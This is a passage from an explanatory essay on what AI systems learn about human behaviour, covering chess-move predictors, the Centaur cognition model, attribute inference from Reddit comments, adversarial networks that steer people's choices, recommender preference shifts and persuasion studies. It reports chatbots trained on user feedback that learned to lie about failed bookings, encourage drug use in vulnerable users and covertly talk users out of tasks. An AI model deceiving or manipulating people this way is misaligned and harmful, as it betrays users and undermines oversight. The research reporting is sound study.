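### The same training for a model that never saw the data

An auditor has to compare the model with a similar one that never saw the relevant data, just as Ebbinghaus had to compare the old list of syllables with a new one. She has to give both models the same further training. If they improve equally fast, she can't attribute the speed to that data.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) used this control when a model did badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. The researchers had filtered such material out of its training data, but the filter might also have removed practice with multiple-choice questions. They gave the filtered model and an unfiltered one the same multiple-choice practice, with no dangerous biology in it. The filtered model still did significantly worse, so unfamiliarity with the format probably does not explain its low score.

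A similar experiment used protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compared a model trained without viral proteins, one trained with them, and a filtered model that later received the missing data. The researchers tested how well each model's scores ranked proteins by their laboratory-measured properties. On viral proteins, the filtered model's rank correlation was 0.116 lower than the unfiltered model's. After both models had the same fine-tuning, it was still 0.063 lower, while the model that had received the missing data was within 0.001 of the unfiltered one.

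This suggests that the unfiltered model learned something from the original viral data that the fine-tuning did not replace. On non-viral proteins, the final difference was only 0.010, so the filtered model was not simply worse at everything. The remaining viral gap had a 95% confidence interval of 0.033 to 0.097, but the evidence for it is inconclusive because it was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

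For the haggling system, the best control would be a copy with the same size and general training, fine-tuned on records in which buyers have no preference for round numbers. The auditor would train both on the same questions about buyers until they reached the same loss on new questions. If the original system needs 12 bits and the control needs 60, then

savings = (60 − 12)/60 = 80%.

If both need 12 bits, the system may have learned quickly because it already understood the question format, or because both copies had read about round numbers in a marketing textbook. The common target matters because a control that learned nothing would have an EDL near zero and could look like the faster learner. The auditor should also tune the training settings separately for each model, as Glarou and Jaggi did, and repeat the training with several random seeds.

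Savings of 80% would be good evidence that the haggling records had left something useful in the system. As with a high probe score, the auditor would still have to check whether the forecasts the system made before the extra training depended on what the records had left.

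## What models trained on human records learn about people

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that AI safety researchers should put more effort into systems that don't use human models. They use the term for anything a system learns about what people value, approve of or do. Their typical example is a system that predicts whether people will approve of a described outcome.

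Kumar and Garrabrant's main concern about AI systems that model people is that inspecting their work becomes less reliable. Suppose a system designs a transit network for a new city, and the inspectors like the design. If the system knows about transport but not about people, it can't aim to please the inspectors, so a design that looks good probably is good. A system that also knows what people find convincing may have produced a bad design that looks good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. Suppose half of all designs are good, and inspectors like 90% of the good ones. If they like only 10% of the bad designs from a system without a human model, their approval raises the probability that a design is good from 50% to 90%. If a system with a human model can make 80% of its bad designs look good, approval raises the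 probability only to 53%.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. If a programmer gets a plus or minus sign wrong, a system meant to satisfy people's preferences might act against those preferences, while the same mistake in a puzzle-solving system would probably do less harm. A system that understands people is also closer to one that manipulates them. Two further risks are more speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that predicts people who pursue goals might develop a part that pursues its own goals. They think human models increase this last risk only slightly.

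Kumar and Garrabrant have doubts about their own proposal to build AI systems that don't model people. A system that can't work out what people mean is hard to instruct, and modelling people may be the best way to do many useful tasks. Other researchers object that people can hardly oversee a system's reasoning without teaching it something about themselves. Kumar and Garrabrant also point out that even an abstract puzzle carries some information about its designer. They suggest training in computer-generated virtual worlds, which should reveal less about people than human text and video.

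Researchers can measure how much leaks in, and some of the best measurements come from chess.

### Maia and the moves people play

A record of a chess game lists the moves but not what the players noticed. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) trained nine networks, called Maia, on such records from the website Lichess. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in a different rating band, with the bands ranging from 1100 to 1900. The average player on the site had a rating of about 1525. Maia predicts the next move from the position and the previous twelve moves, without searching ahead.

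They compared Maia with two very strong programs. Stockfish searches ahead using rules that experts helped write, and Leela learned by playing against itself.

| Program | Highest share of human moves predicted | Rating of the players it predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on 1500-rated players | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9% | 1900 |
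| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, searching 15 moves deep | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, searching one move deep | 39.1% | 1900 |

Leela was trained without human games, yet it predicted up to 46% of people's moves. Good players often find good moves, so a program can predict many of them just by playing well. That makes Leela's score a useful baseline, like the ones Garg used for probes. Maia beat this baseline, and each version was best at predicting players near the level it was trained on, which is evidence that it learned about people. Every version of Stockfish, however weak, was best at predicting the strongest players. Limiting its search makes it play worse without making its mistakes resemble a beginner's.

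Letting the chess model Maia search ahead even a little lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points, possibly because search finds refutations that the players overlooked.

Maia predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones, but it predicted even blunders better than Leela did. A blunder here is a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder. Given the position, the ratings and the clock, it was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The move predictors did far worse at this task.

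A network that predicts mistakes well can therefore be poor at flagging them. Maia learned what people play, and nobody trained it to judge what they should have played. A program could fill the gap by adding up Maia's probabilities for the bad moves:

P(blunder) = Σ P(move), over all moves that Stockfish counts as blunders.

But then Stockfish would supply the knowledge of which moves are bad. McIlroy-Young and colleagues don't say how they turned move predictions into warnings, so the warnings may have failed more because of the method than because of what Maia had learned.

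### Clocks, styles and a language model

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested the current version, Maia-3, on 884,049 positions from online games. Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of the moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia.

GPT-3.5 predicted 53.7% of the moves in the same positions. OpenAI built it as a general language model, so it presumably learned how people play from game records in its training text. The comparison with Maia-2 somewhat favors GPT-3.5, because it received the earlier moves of each game and Maia-2 did not. Still, the result shows that a company can build a decent predictor of human chess moves without intending to.

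Other chess models have learned more specific facts about people. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a network that also takes the players' remaining time as input. It beat Maia-3 at predicting human moves by 1.3 percentage points overall and by 4.9 points when players had almost run out of time. Maia-3 had no training on such positions, which could explain part of the gap. But shuffling the time information removed 4.3 of the 4.9 points, so the network had evidently learned how time pressure changes people's play.

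Moves also reveal who is playing. *Matilda* (2026) reviews earlier work in which one network learned to re-identify players from their style of play, and another learned to predict an individual's moves from about 20 games, compared with at least 5,000 for an older method.

### The threat a novice overlooks

The chess model Maia-2 seems to represent a threat internally even when it predicts that a novice will miss it. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder when given a low rating and the best move when given a high one. They trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were right 96% of the time on average, and their accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point across ratings.

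This is weak evidence on its own, because Maia-2 receives the whole position whatever the rating, and a probe could work out the concepts from that. Jiao and colleagues therefore also retrained only the output layer, which turns the model's internal activity into a move. At ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when they trained the new layer only on activity from the highest rating. So when the model was predicting a novice's moves, its internal activity already contained most of the information needed to find the best move.

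The researchers trained a separate output layer for each concept and tested it on positions where that concept mattered, which gave the layer a hint that a novice doesn't get. On positions involving other concepts, the new layers mostly did worse than the original. In another experiment, the researchers left the weights unchanged and amplified the features associated with a concept. This raised the share of best moves at low ratings to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%.

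So Maia-2 seems to represent the threat at every rating, and the rating changes how much the threat affects the predicted move. The model can't state this, but researchers with a list of concepts can partly state it by counting the threats that its predicted moves for low-rated players do not address. In Neuweg's terms, this is tacit knowledge in the weak sense, since an observer can state it. Adding language to the input would not be enough for the model to state it itself. *UniMaia* (2026) describes a chess network that people can steer with written instructions, but its output is still a move.

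### Centaur

Psychologists have a much broader predictor, Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They compiled the records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, into a text dataset called Psych-101. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the description of the experiment and the participant's record so far.

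Centaur predicted the choices of participants it had not trained on better than existing psychological models did. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critical commentary, reports that it did so in 159 of 160 experiments. One task in the training data was about spaceships searching other planets for treasure, and Centaur could still predict people's choices when Binz and colleagues changed the story to one about magic carpets. It could also predict choices when the structure of a task changed, and in some new subject areas.

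They also claimed that Centaur captures human cognition, in addition to predicting behaviour. One piece of evidence came from brain scans of people reading sentences. Centaur's internal activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did, but the correlation was only 0.007 higher.

Critics disputed this claim. In *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, researchers deleted the instructions from an experiment, deleted the rest of the context as well, or replaced the instructions with misleading ones. A person could not do the task properly under any of these conditions, but Centaur still generally predicted the original participants' choices better than the psychological models did. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises a similar suspicion.

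When Centaur doesn't have the instructions, it may be predicting people's choices from their earlier ones. Someone who has just pressed the left button five times will often press it again, whatever the experiment is about. Changing the story does little to rule this out, because people who tend to repeat their choices would also do so in a story about magic carpets. A better test would use pairs of tasks in which participants have made the same choices so far but the instructions should lead them to choose differently next.

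Other critics looked at abilities outside the training data. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Science (2025) reported that it recalled far more digits than people can and responded at superhuman speed. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) compares Centaur to neural networks that forecast the weather, and concludes that it is unsurprising that a large network finds regularities in a large dataset. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that researchers must examine the training data before interpreting the model's success.

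These are good objections to the claim that Centaur works the way a mind does, but they matter less to the question of what it has learned about people. People tend to repeat their last choice, and a system that relies on this tendency has learned something true, though unremarkable, about them. The critics still give reason to doubt that Centaur's accuracy would carry over to a marketplace or a negotiation, where the records look nothing like a laboratory transcript.

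Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to find a pattern that people could state. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning language model, to generate an explanation of the choices. Its explanation was that participants picked the product with more positive ratings and, if there was a tie, followed the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. In those cases, participants had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. The researchers therefore replaced the two-step rule with a weighted average of the two strategies.

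They scored each version by its AIC, which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for adjustable parameters, so lower is better. The first formula scored 181.7, the revised one 71.7 and Centaur 72.5. The revised formula fitted the choices about as well as Centaur did, and a person can read it. The researchers used Centaur only to find where their explanation was incomplete, not as an explanation itself. An auditor could use a predictor of haggling in the same way.

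### Guessing who wrote a comment

Language models also learn to recognise what kind of person wrote a text. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) gave models the comments of individual Reddit users and asked them to guess personal attributes. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the test covered 520 profiles and eight attributes, including age, occupation, income and place of birth, and that GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time. At best, one of a model's first three guesses was right 95% of the time.

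People had labelled the profiles by hand, so these scores partly measure agreement with careful human readers. But the models did the work at about a hundredth of the cost, and tools that remove identifying details from text did not stop them. These results are now three years old, but *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) still uses a version of the same prompt to test defences. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert investigator, reason about the content and the language, and give its three best guesses.

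Models don't need specific training to learn to infer things about a writer. People from Glasgow and Texas tend to choose different words, so a network can predict the next word better if it can infer where the writer is from. Removing every psychology textbook from the training text would leave these differences in word choice intact.

Unlike Maia, a language model can state what it has inferred about a writer and give a reason, such as a mention of a local tram line. The reason may be genuine, or the model may have made it up afterwards, as Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently did when it explained how it adds. Either way, the stated inference concerns one person, and a model that can place a writer in Glasgow may still be unable to state the general differences in wording it relied on.

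### More rational than people are

Models' general claims about how people behave are their least reliable statements. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models' predictions of choices between gambles, using 9,831 problems that people had already answered. Suppose the options are $5 for certain or a 60% chance of $10. The gamble is worth $6 on average, so someone who maximised expected value would always take it, but many people prefer the certain $5.

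When GPT-4o reasoned before it answered, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. GPT-4o predicted less rational choices for monkeys, and those predictions were closer to what people did.

The results for GPT-4 Turbo show what reasoning changed:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of its predictions with expected value | 0.41 | 0.93 |
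| Correlation of its predictions with people's choices | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mean squared error in predicting people's choices | 0.137 | 0.160 |

Reasoning made the model follow the textbook theory of rational choice far more closely, but its predictions of people's choices hardly improved, and on one measure they got worse. This is similar to the gap in *SimpleToM*, except that here the model consistently applied an explicit theory, and the theory was wrong about people. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may not use it.

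People also tend to overestimate how rational others' choices are. In a second experiment, the models saw what somebody had chosen and inferred what that person liked. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's inferences. The models may have learned how people explain behaviour rather than how people behave. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) found something similar in a study of health habits. Models predicted what people would do about as well as human raters did, and both sets of predictions differed from what people actually did.

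Liu, Geng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a language model fine-tuned on these same choices predicted them about as well as specialised models did. The errors therefore do not show that a language model is unable to learn how people gamble.

Training a model as an assistant also affects how well it predicts people. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models before and after such training. They measured the probabilities the models gave to 10,050 choices people had made in multi-round games such as bargaining. In 213 of 235 valid comparisons, the version without assistant training predicted people better. Telling the models to predict what a human would do did not change this.

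The result reversed when people had no history with an opponent. The assistants won about four times as often in single-round games and about twice as often for lotteries. They did better even in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues suggest that companies train assistants towards behaviour that people approve of, which describes a first move fairly well but leaves out grudges and retaliation. The win counts do not show how large the differences were, and the people in these games were playing against language models, though most didn't know it.

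*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of studies on how models themselves play games, concludes that models are usually fairer, more cooperative or closer to the game-theoretic solution than people are. That alone does not show what models expect of people, since a generous player can still expect others to be selfish.

### Asking a predictor about its own predictions

To test whether a model can state what it has learned about people, researchers would have to measure an effect in the model's predictions of human behaviour, then ask the same model about that effect. No published study seems to do exactly this. The closest may be *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), which gave models 59 questions from a survey of Americans' economic opinions. The researchers sometimes had the model answer many times as a respondent and added up the answers, and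 sometimes asked it directly what share of people would choose each option.

The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's percentages and the real ones, so 0 is perfect and 1 is completely wrong. Giving every option an equal share would score 0.271.

| | Error when stating the shares | Error when answering as respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before assistant training | 0.236 | 0.263 |
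| Qwen3-14B after | 0.213 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 32B before assistant training | 0.223 | 0.274 |
| Olmo 3 32B after | 0.185 | 0.427 |

After assistant training, the models described public opinion better but imitated it much worse, which is the reverse of tacit knowledge. The imitation got worse partly because the assistants kept giving nearly the same answer, even when the researchers raised the randomness of their output. But playing a respondent is a different task from forecasting one, so the gap may reflect the assistants' acting more than their knowledge.

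A more direct experiment could use Centaur, which still has a language model's vocabulary. Researchers would choose a few dozen effects and write two versions of a problem for each, differing only in the feature that matters. The size of an effect in Centaur's forecasts, *f*, is the difference between the probabilities it gives to a choice in the two versions. The stated size, *s*, is the difference between the shares it gives when asked how many people would make that choice. The original Llama would answer the same questions as a control:

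gain from training = *r*(*s* of Centaur, *f* of Centaur) − *r*(*s* of Llama, *f* of Centaur),

where *r* is the correlation across effects. If the gain is near zero, Centaur can't report any more about its forecasts than Llama could guess from textbooks.

A better test would plant a new effect in the records, because Llama's training data already describes the famous ones. The researchers could train one copy of Llama on records altered so that participants slightly favour whichever option has the longer name, and a second copy on records altered so that they avoid it. Both copies would also need ordinary questions in their training, since a model trained only on choices might answer every question with a choice. The researchers would then check that each copy predicts its own planted effect in new experiments, and ask each whether people prefer longer names.

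The models trained on distances could name the hidden city, which suggests that the copies might give opposite answers, each correct about its own records. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that a slight tendency spread over thousands of choices could be much harder to report. If the copies made opposite forecasts but gave the same answer, an auditor who only asked questions could not tell them apart.

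## Whether influencing people requires explicit psychology

Maia and Centaur predict what people will do, but they don't try to change it. To influence somebody, a system also has to choose its own actions. There is a short argument that it could do this without being able to state anything about psychology:

1. To steer people, a system only needs to know which of its actions lead to which responses.
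2. It can learn this from records of how people responded, or by trying actions and seeing what happens.
3. Neither way of learning requires statements about psychology.
4. So a system that fails every question about psychology could still steer people.

In the simplest case, the system picks the action *a* with the highest value of

P(desired response | situation, *a*).

If an action also affects what people do later, the system has to add up the expected results of the later steps. Either way, its estimates must be accurate, but it doesn't need an explanation of them.

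The first premise holds only if the system has learned what its actions *cause*. Suppose buyers in the haggling records accept 60% of round opening prices and 50% of other opening prices, but only because sellers in a hurry tend to round their prices and also ask for less. A system trained on these records would predict buyers' replies well, but it would gain nothing by rounding its own prices without lowering them. To learn the effect of rounding, it needs records in which somebody chose prices at random, or a chance to experiment.

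### Three games against a small network

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built such a system and tested it on people. They first trained a network to imitate players of a simple game. At each step, the network received the player's last choice, the result of that choice and anything new on the screen, and gave a probability for each possible next choice.

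They then trained a second network, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against the imitator. The adversary controlled part of the game and earned a reward when the imitator did what the researchers wanted. Finally, the adversary played against real people.

| Game | What the adversary controlled | People used to train the imitator | People the adversary faced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
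| Choosing between two squares | Which squares would pay | 484 | 157 | They chose the target square 70% of the time, against an even split of 50% |
| Pressing a key at some signals but not others | The order of the signals | 770 | 139 | They made 11.7 mistakes on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investing with a partner, adversary rewarded for profit | The share of each investment it returned | 232 | 209 | It earned more than a partner who returned random shares |
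| The same game, adversary rewarded for equal earnings | The same | 232 | 155 | The gap in earnings was smaller than with a random partner |

In the first game, the adversary had to assign exactly 25 payouts to each square, so it couldn't make the target square pay more often. It placed payouts on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it, so most went unseen. When a player tried the other square, won nothing and seemed about to switch back, the adversary put a payout there for the next round.

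The signal game had 350 trials, and 90% of the signals called for a key press. The adversary received no information about how a particular player was doing. It put more of the "don't press" signals towards the end, when people made more mistakes, but spread them out enough that players had to stay alert for more than a short stretch.

In the investment game, the player received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of them. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. The profit-seeking version returned a lot in the early rounds, then much less, and nothing in the last round. A person would describe this as winning someone's trust and then exploiting it, but the network had only an estimate of its total earnings for each share it could return.

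These experiments are strong evidence for the second and third premises. According to Dezfouli and colleagues, the imitator's memory had three units in the investment game and at most ten in the others. Neither network could produce a sentence, so neither could answer a question about psychology. The training data for two of the games also met the causal condition, because the partner's returns and the order of the signals were random.

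The researchers did not tell either network how people react to a payout or a broken promise, which was the knowledge the adversary used. One could still object that they supplied the psychology by choosing the games, deciding what to record and setting the goals, but a better objection is that the games were very narrow. The adversary never had more than five options at a time, and nobody had to work out which facts about the players mattered.

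The 50% benchmark in the first game is also easy to beat, because a person with a simple idea, such as putting the target's payouts early, might do so too. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched a competition to compare psychological principles stated in words with quantitative models of choice. *Towards Choice Engineering* (2025) reports that quantitative models were the most effective at biasing people's choices. But this doesn't show that tacit knowledge beats explicit knowledge, because a formula for how people learn from rewards is itself an explicit theory.

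### Learning from clicks and approval

Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a person sees, learn from people's reactions on a far larger scale. Many are designed to increase engagement, such as clicks or viewing time. If some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, a system can raise engagement by shifting people toward the easier ones.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, demonstrated this with simulated users. They represented a user's preferences by a vector *u* and an item by a vector *x*, so that the user got *u*·*x* from the item. The chance of choosing an item was proportional to

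(share of such items on offer) × e^(*β u*·*x*).

A higher *β* makes choices more predictable. Carroll and colleagues gave users with certain preferences a higher *β*, which meant that a recommender could get more engagement from them. They then compared a recommender that considered only the next choice with others that planned ahead:

| | Considers only the next choice | Plans ahead | Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifting preferences |
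|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, by users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value of the same items, by users' original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |

The system that planned ahead got the most engagement, but the items users ended up choosing had no value by their original preferences. Nobody had told the system to change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues say they chose the set-up to make the incentive to do so visible, and they also wrote the rule by which users' preferences changed. So the simulation shows that a recommender can find this strategy if people's preferences change in this way, but it doesn't show that they do change this way.

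Experiments with real users have had mixed results. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues. Users who switched from a chronological feed to one selected by the platform became more engaged, and their political opinions became more conservative. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports that earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram reduced people's exposure to like-minded sources or to reshared posts without making their attitudes less polarised. The result from X suggests that a feed can change opinions without being designed to. But the change may have been a side effect of promoting posts that attract attention, so it does not show that the system had learned to change people's minds.

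Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a similar incentive in language models. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of the users would reward encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and to give the others sound advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

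Attempts to prevent such behaviour sometimes made it subtler. In another setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and it learned to lie to users by saying the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination.

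This skill was partly explicit. When Williams and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning before answering, it sometimes described its plan to manipulate the user, usually claiming this was for the user's own good. When they confronted a model about treating users differently, it sometimes correctly replied that it tailored its answers. They had not trained it to explain itself, so it had picked up some explicit knowledge along with the skill, like the models that named the hidden city.

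The models in this experiment are now old, and the simulated users may have been easier to influence than people are. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with real users. Later studies have mostly measured how well language models persuade people when told to.

### What the persuasion studies measure

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, analysed 18,978 text conversations, most about British policy, with 6,923 people. AI models moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 17 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 6 pence, compared with an unrelated conversation.

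The AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to have come from the volume of information it provided. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than coached debaters.

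The coaching let forty-three debaters practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily have been chance. Knowing how the AI persuaded people did not enable them to do it equally well, perhaps because they could not type as fast as the AI.

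A conversation in a paid study is very different from everyday use of a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used a chatbot for ordinary purposes for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used the normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

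Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which was too small to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a ballot question, these shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points.

Part of the reason is that 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the argument. But even among those who did, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only about 0.07 standard deviations. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations, but their views changed no more than other people's. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words naming the policy per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

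Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power models show in studies has not appeared outside them. That may be partly because it is harder to observe there.

These studies help show how large the effects of AI persuasion can be, but they provide little evidence about tacit skill. Models such as Claude and GPT can discuss persuasion at length, so they may have used explicit knowledge of psychology. They may also have needed hardly any psychology, since many of their arguments consisted of facts about the policy. The covert chatbot followed written instructions and had no training on which remarks had changed people's minds, so its small effect doesn't show what a system with that feedback could achieve.

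*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) addresses the question more directly. As its title indicates, the study concludes that models can persuade without planning theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others believe and want, and to plan around it. This supports the argument, but a model that persuades without this ability might still use some explicit psychology.

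### Where a theory would help

A learned table of actions and responses is reliable only in situations like those it was learned from. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that an adversary may push people into situations absent from the imitator's training data, where its predictions are poor. In the game with two squares, the adversary got the imitator to choose the target 76.4% of the time but real people only 70%. This gap may also have arisen because the players differed from those in the training data.

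Changing the opponent reduced the adversaries' success much more, because each had learned to steer one kind of player. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a simple formula that adjusts its estimate of an option after each result. This adversary got Q-learning to choose the target about 73% of the time, but got the imitator of people to do so only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on people succeeded against Q-learning only 55% of the time.

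An explicit theory can carry over to new situations better than learned estimates do. Suppose the haggling system has learned that buyers like 50 and 100, and its owner moves it to a country where a bicycle costs two million units of the local currency. Its estimates are useless there, but somebody who knows that people like round numbers can try two million straight away. A wrong theory carries over just as easily, though. When GPT-4o reasoned about gambles, it treated people as far more rational than they are, and a seller who relied on that theory would misjudge buyers everywhere.

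A learned system also needs feedback, and small effects take a lot of it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one message wins more support than another, when about half of people agree anyway, a researcher needs roughly

people per message = 3.92/*δ*²,

where *δ* is the difference in the share who agree. For a difference of 21 percentage points, 89 people per message are enough. For one percentage point, it takes about 39,000. A large platform could run that test in an afternoon if the response is a click. It would be much harder if the response is a vote, which happens every few years and in secret.

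Long delays cause a related problem, because the system has to work out which of many earlier actions produced the result. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the models did not become noticeably more harmful than with one or two steps. That probably reflects the training methods of 2024 more than a permanent limit. The profit-seeking adversary learned to give up money early in a ten-round game, but it could practise without limit against an imitator.

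Without feedback on the particular person, a system has to rely on what it knows about people in general. The signal game shows that this can be enough to produce a small effect. Evidence is inconsistent on whether explicit psychological profiles increase the effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation made little difference.

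The argument therefore holds for narrow tasks with plenty of quick feedback. In a single negotiation of an unfamiliar kind, a system that had learned only from people's reactions would be at a disadvantage against one that also had a correct theory of psychology.

### Whether manipulation requires intent

People may hesitate to call any of this manipulation if the system doesn't know it is dealing with minds. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that distinction, a chatbot that openly argues for a policy with accurate facts is persuading, whatever it knows about psychology.

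*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses four features that a definition of manipulation might include. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It acts with *intent* if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. Its influence is *covert* to the extent that people are unaware of it, and may or may not cause *harm*. According to the paper, covertness is probably necessary, because someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded rather than manipulated.

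Intent is the hardest to settle. Carroll and colleagues report their co-author Henry Ashton's proposal that a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The profit-seeking adversary had five shares to choose from, saw each investment and gained from larger ones. It is less clear that it foresaw the larger investments, because it estimated its total earnings and could do that without representing the next investment separately.

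The adversary in the signal game caused players to make more mistakes, but it fails Ashton's test because it couldn't observe whether a player had made one. If manipulation requires intent in this sense, the adversary did not manipulate anyone, although a system that chose the same order of signals while watching the players might have.

None of Ashton's conditions for intent requires a system to state anything, so manipulation could require intent without requiring explicit psychology. Requiring intent does make manipulation harder to prove, because an auditor has to find out what the system foresees. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system may categorize the world differently from people, so that its planning does not look like planning to change anyone's mind even when that is the result.

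Defining manipulation without intent also causes problems. A system that is still trying actions at random may once do something covert and harmful that happens to raise its reward, and it would be odd to call that manipulation. If the definition left out harm as well, it would include the adversary that aimed for equal earnings, and even a program that chooses maths exercises to help students learn.

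Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. A rule that required intent could exempt a trading or haggling system just because nobody could identify its plans. Asking whether the influence is systematic seems better for preventing harm.

An auditor can test that without reading the system's plans. She can retrain copies of it against simulated buyers who react differently, such as buyers who distrust round numbers, and see whether each copy changes its tactics to keep its influence. Dezfouli's adversaries would pass this test, since the one trained on people and the one trained on Q-learning learned to steer their opponents in quite different ways.
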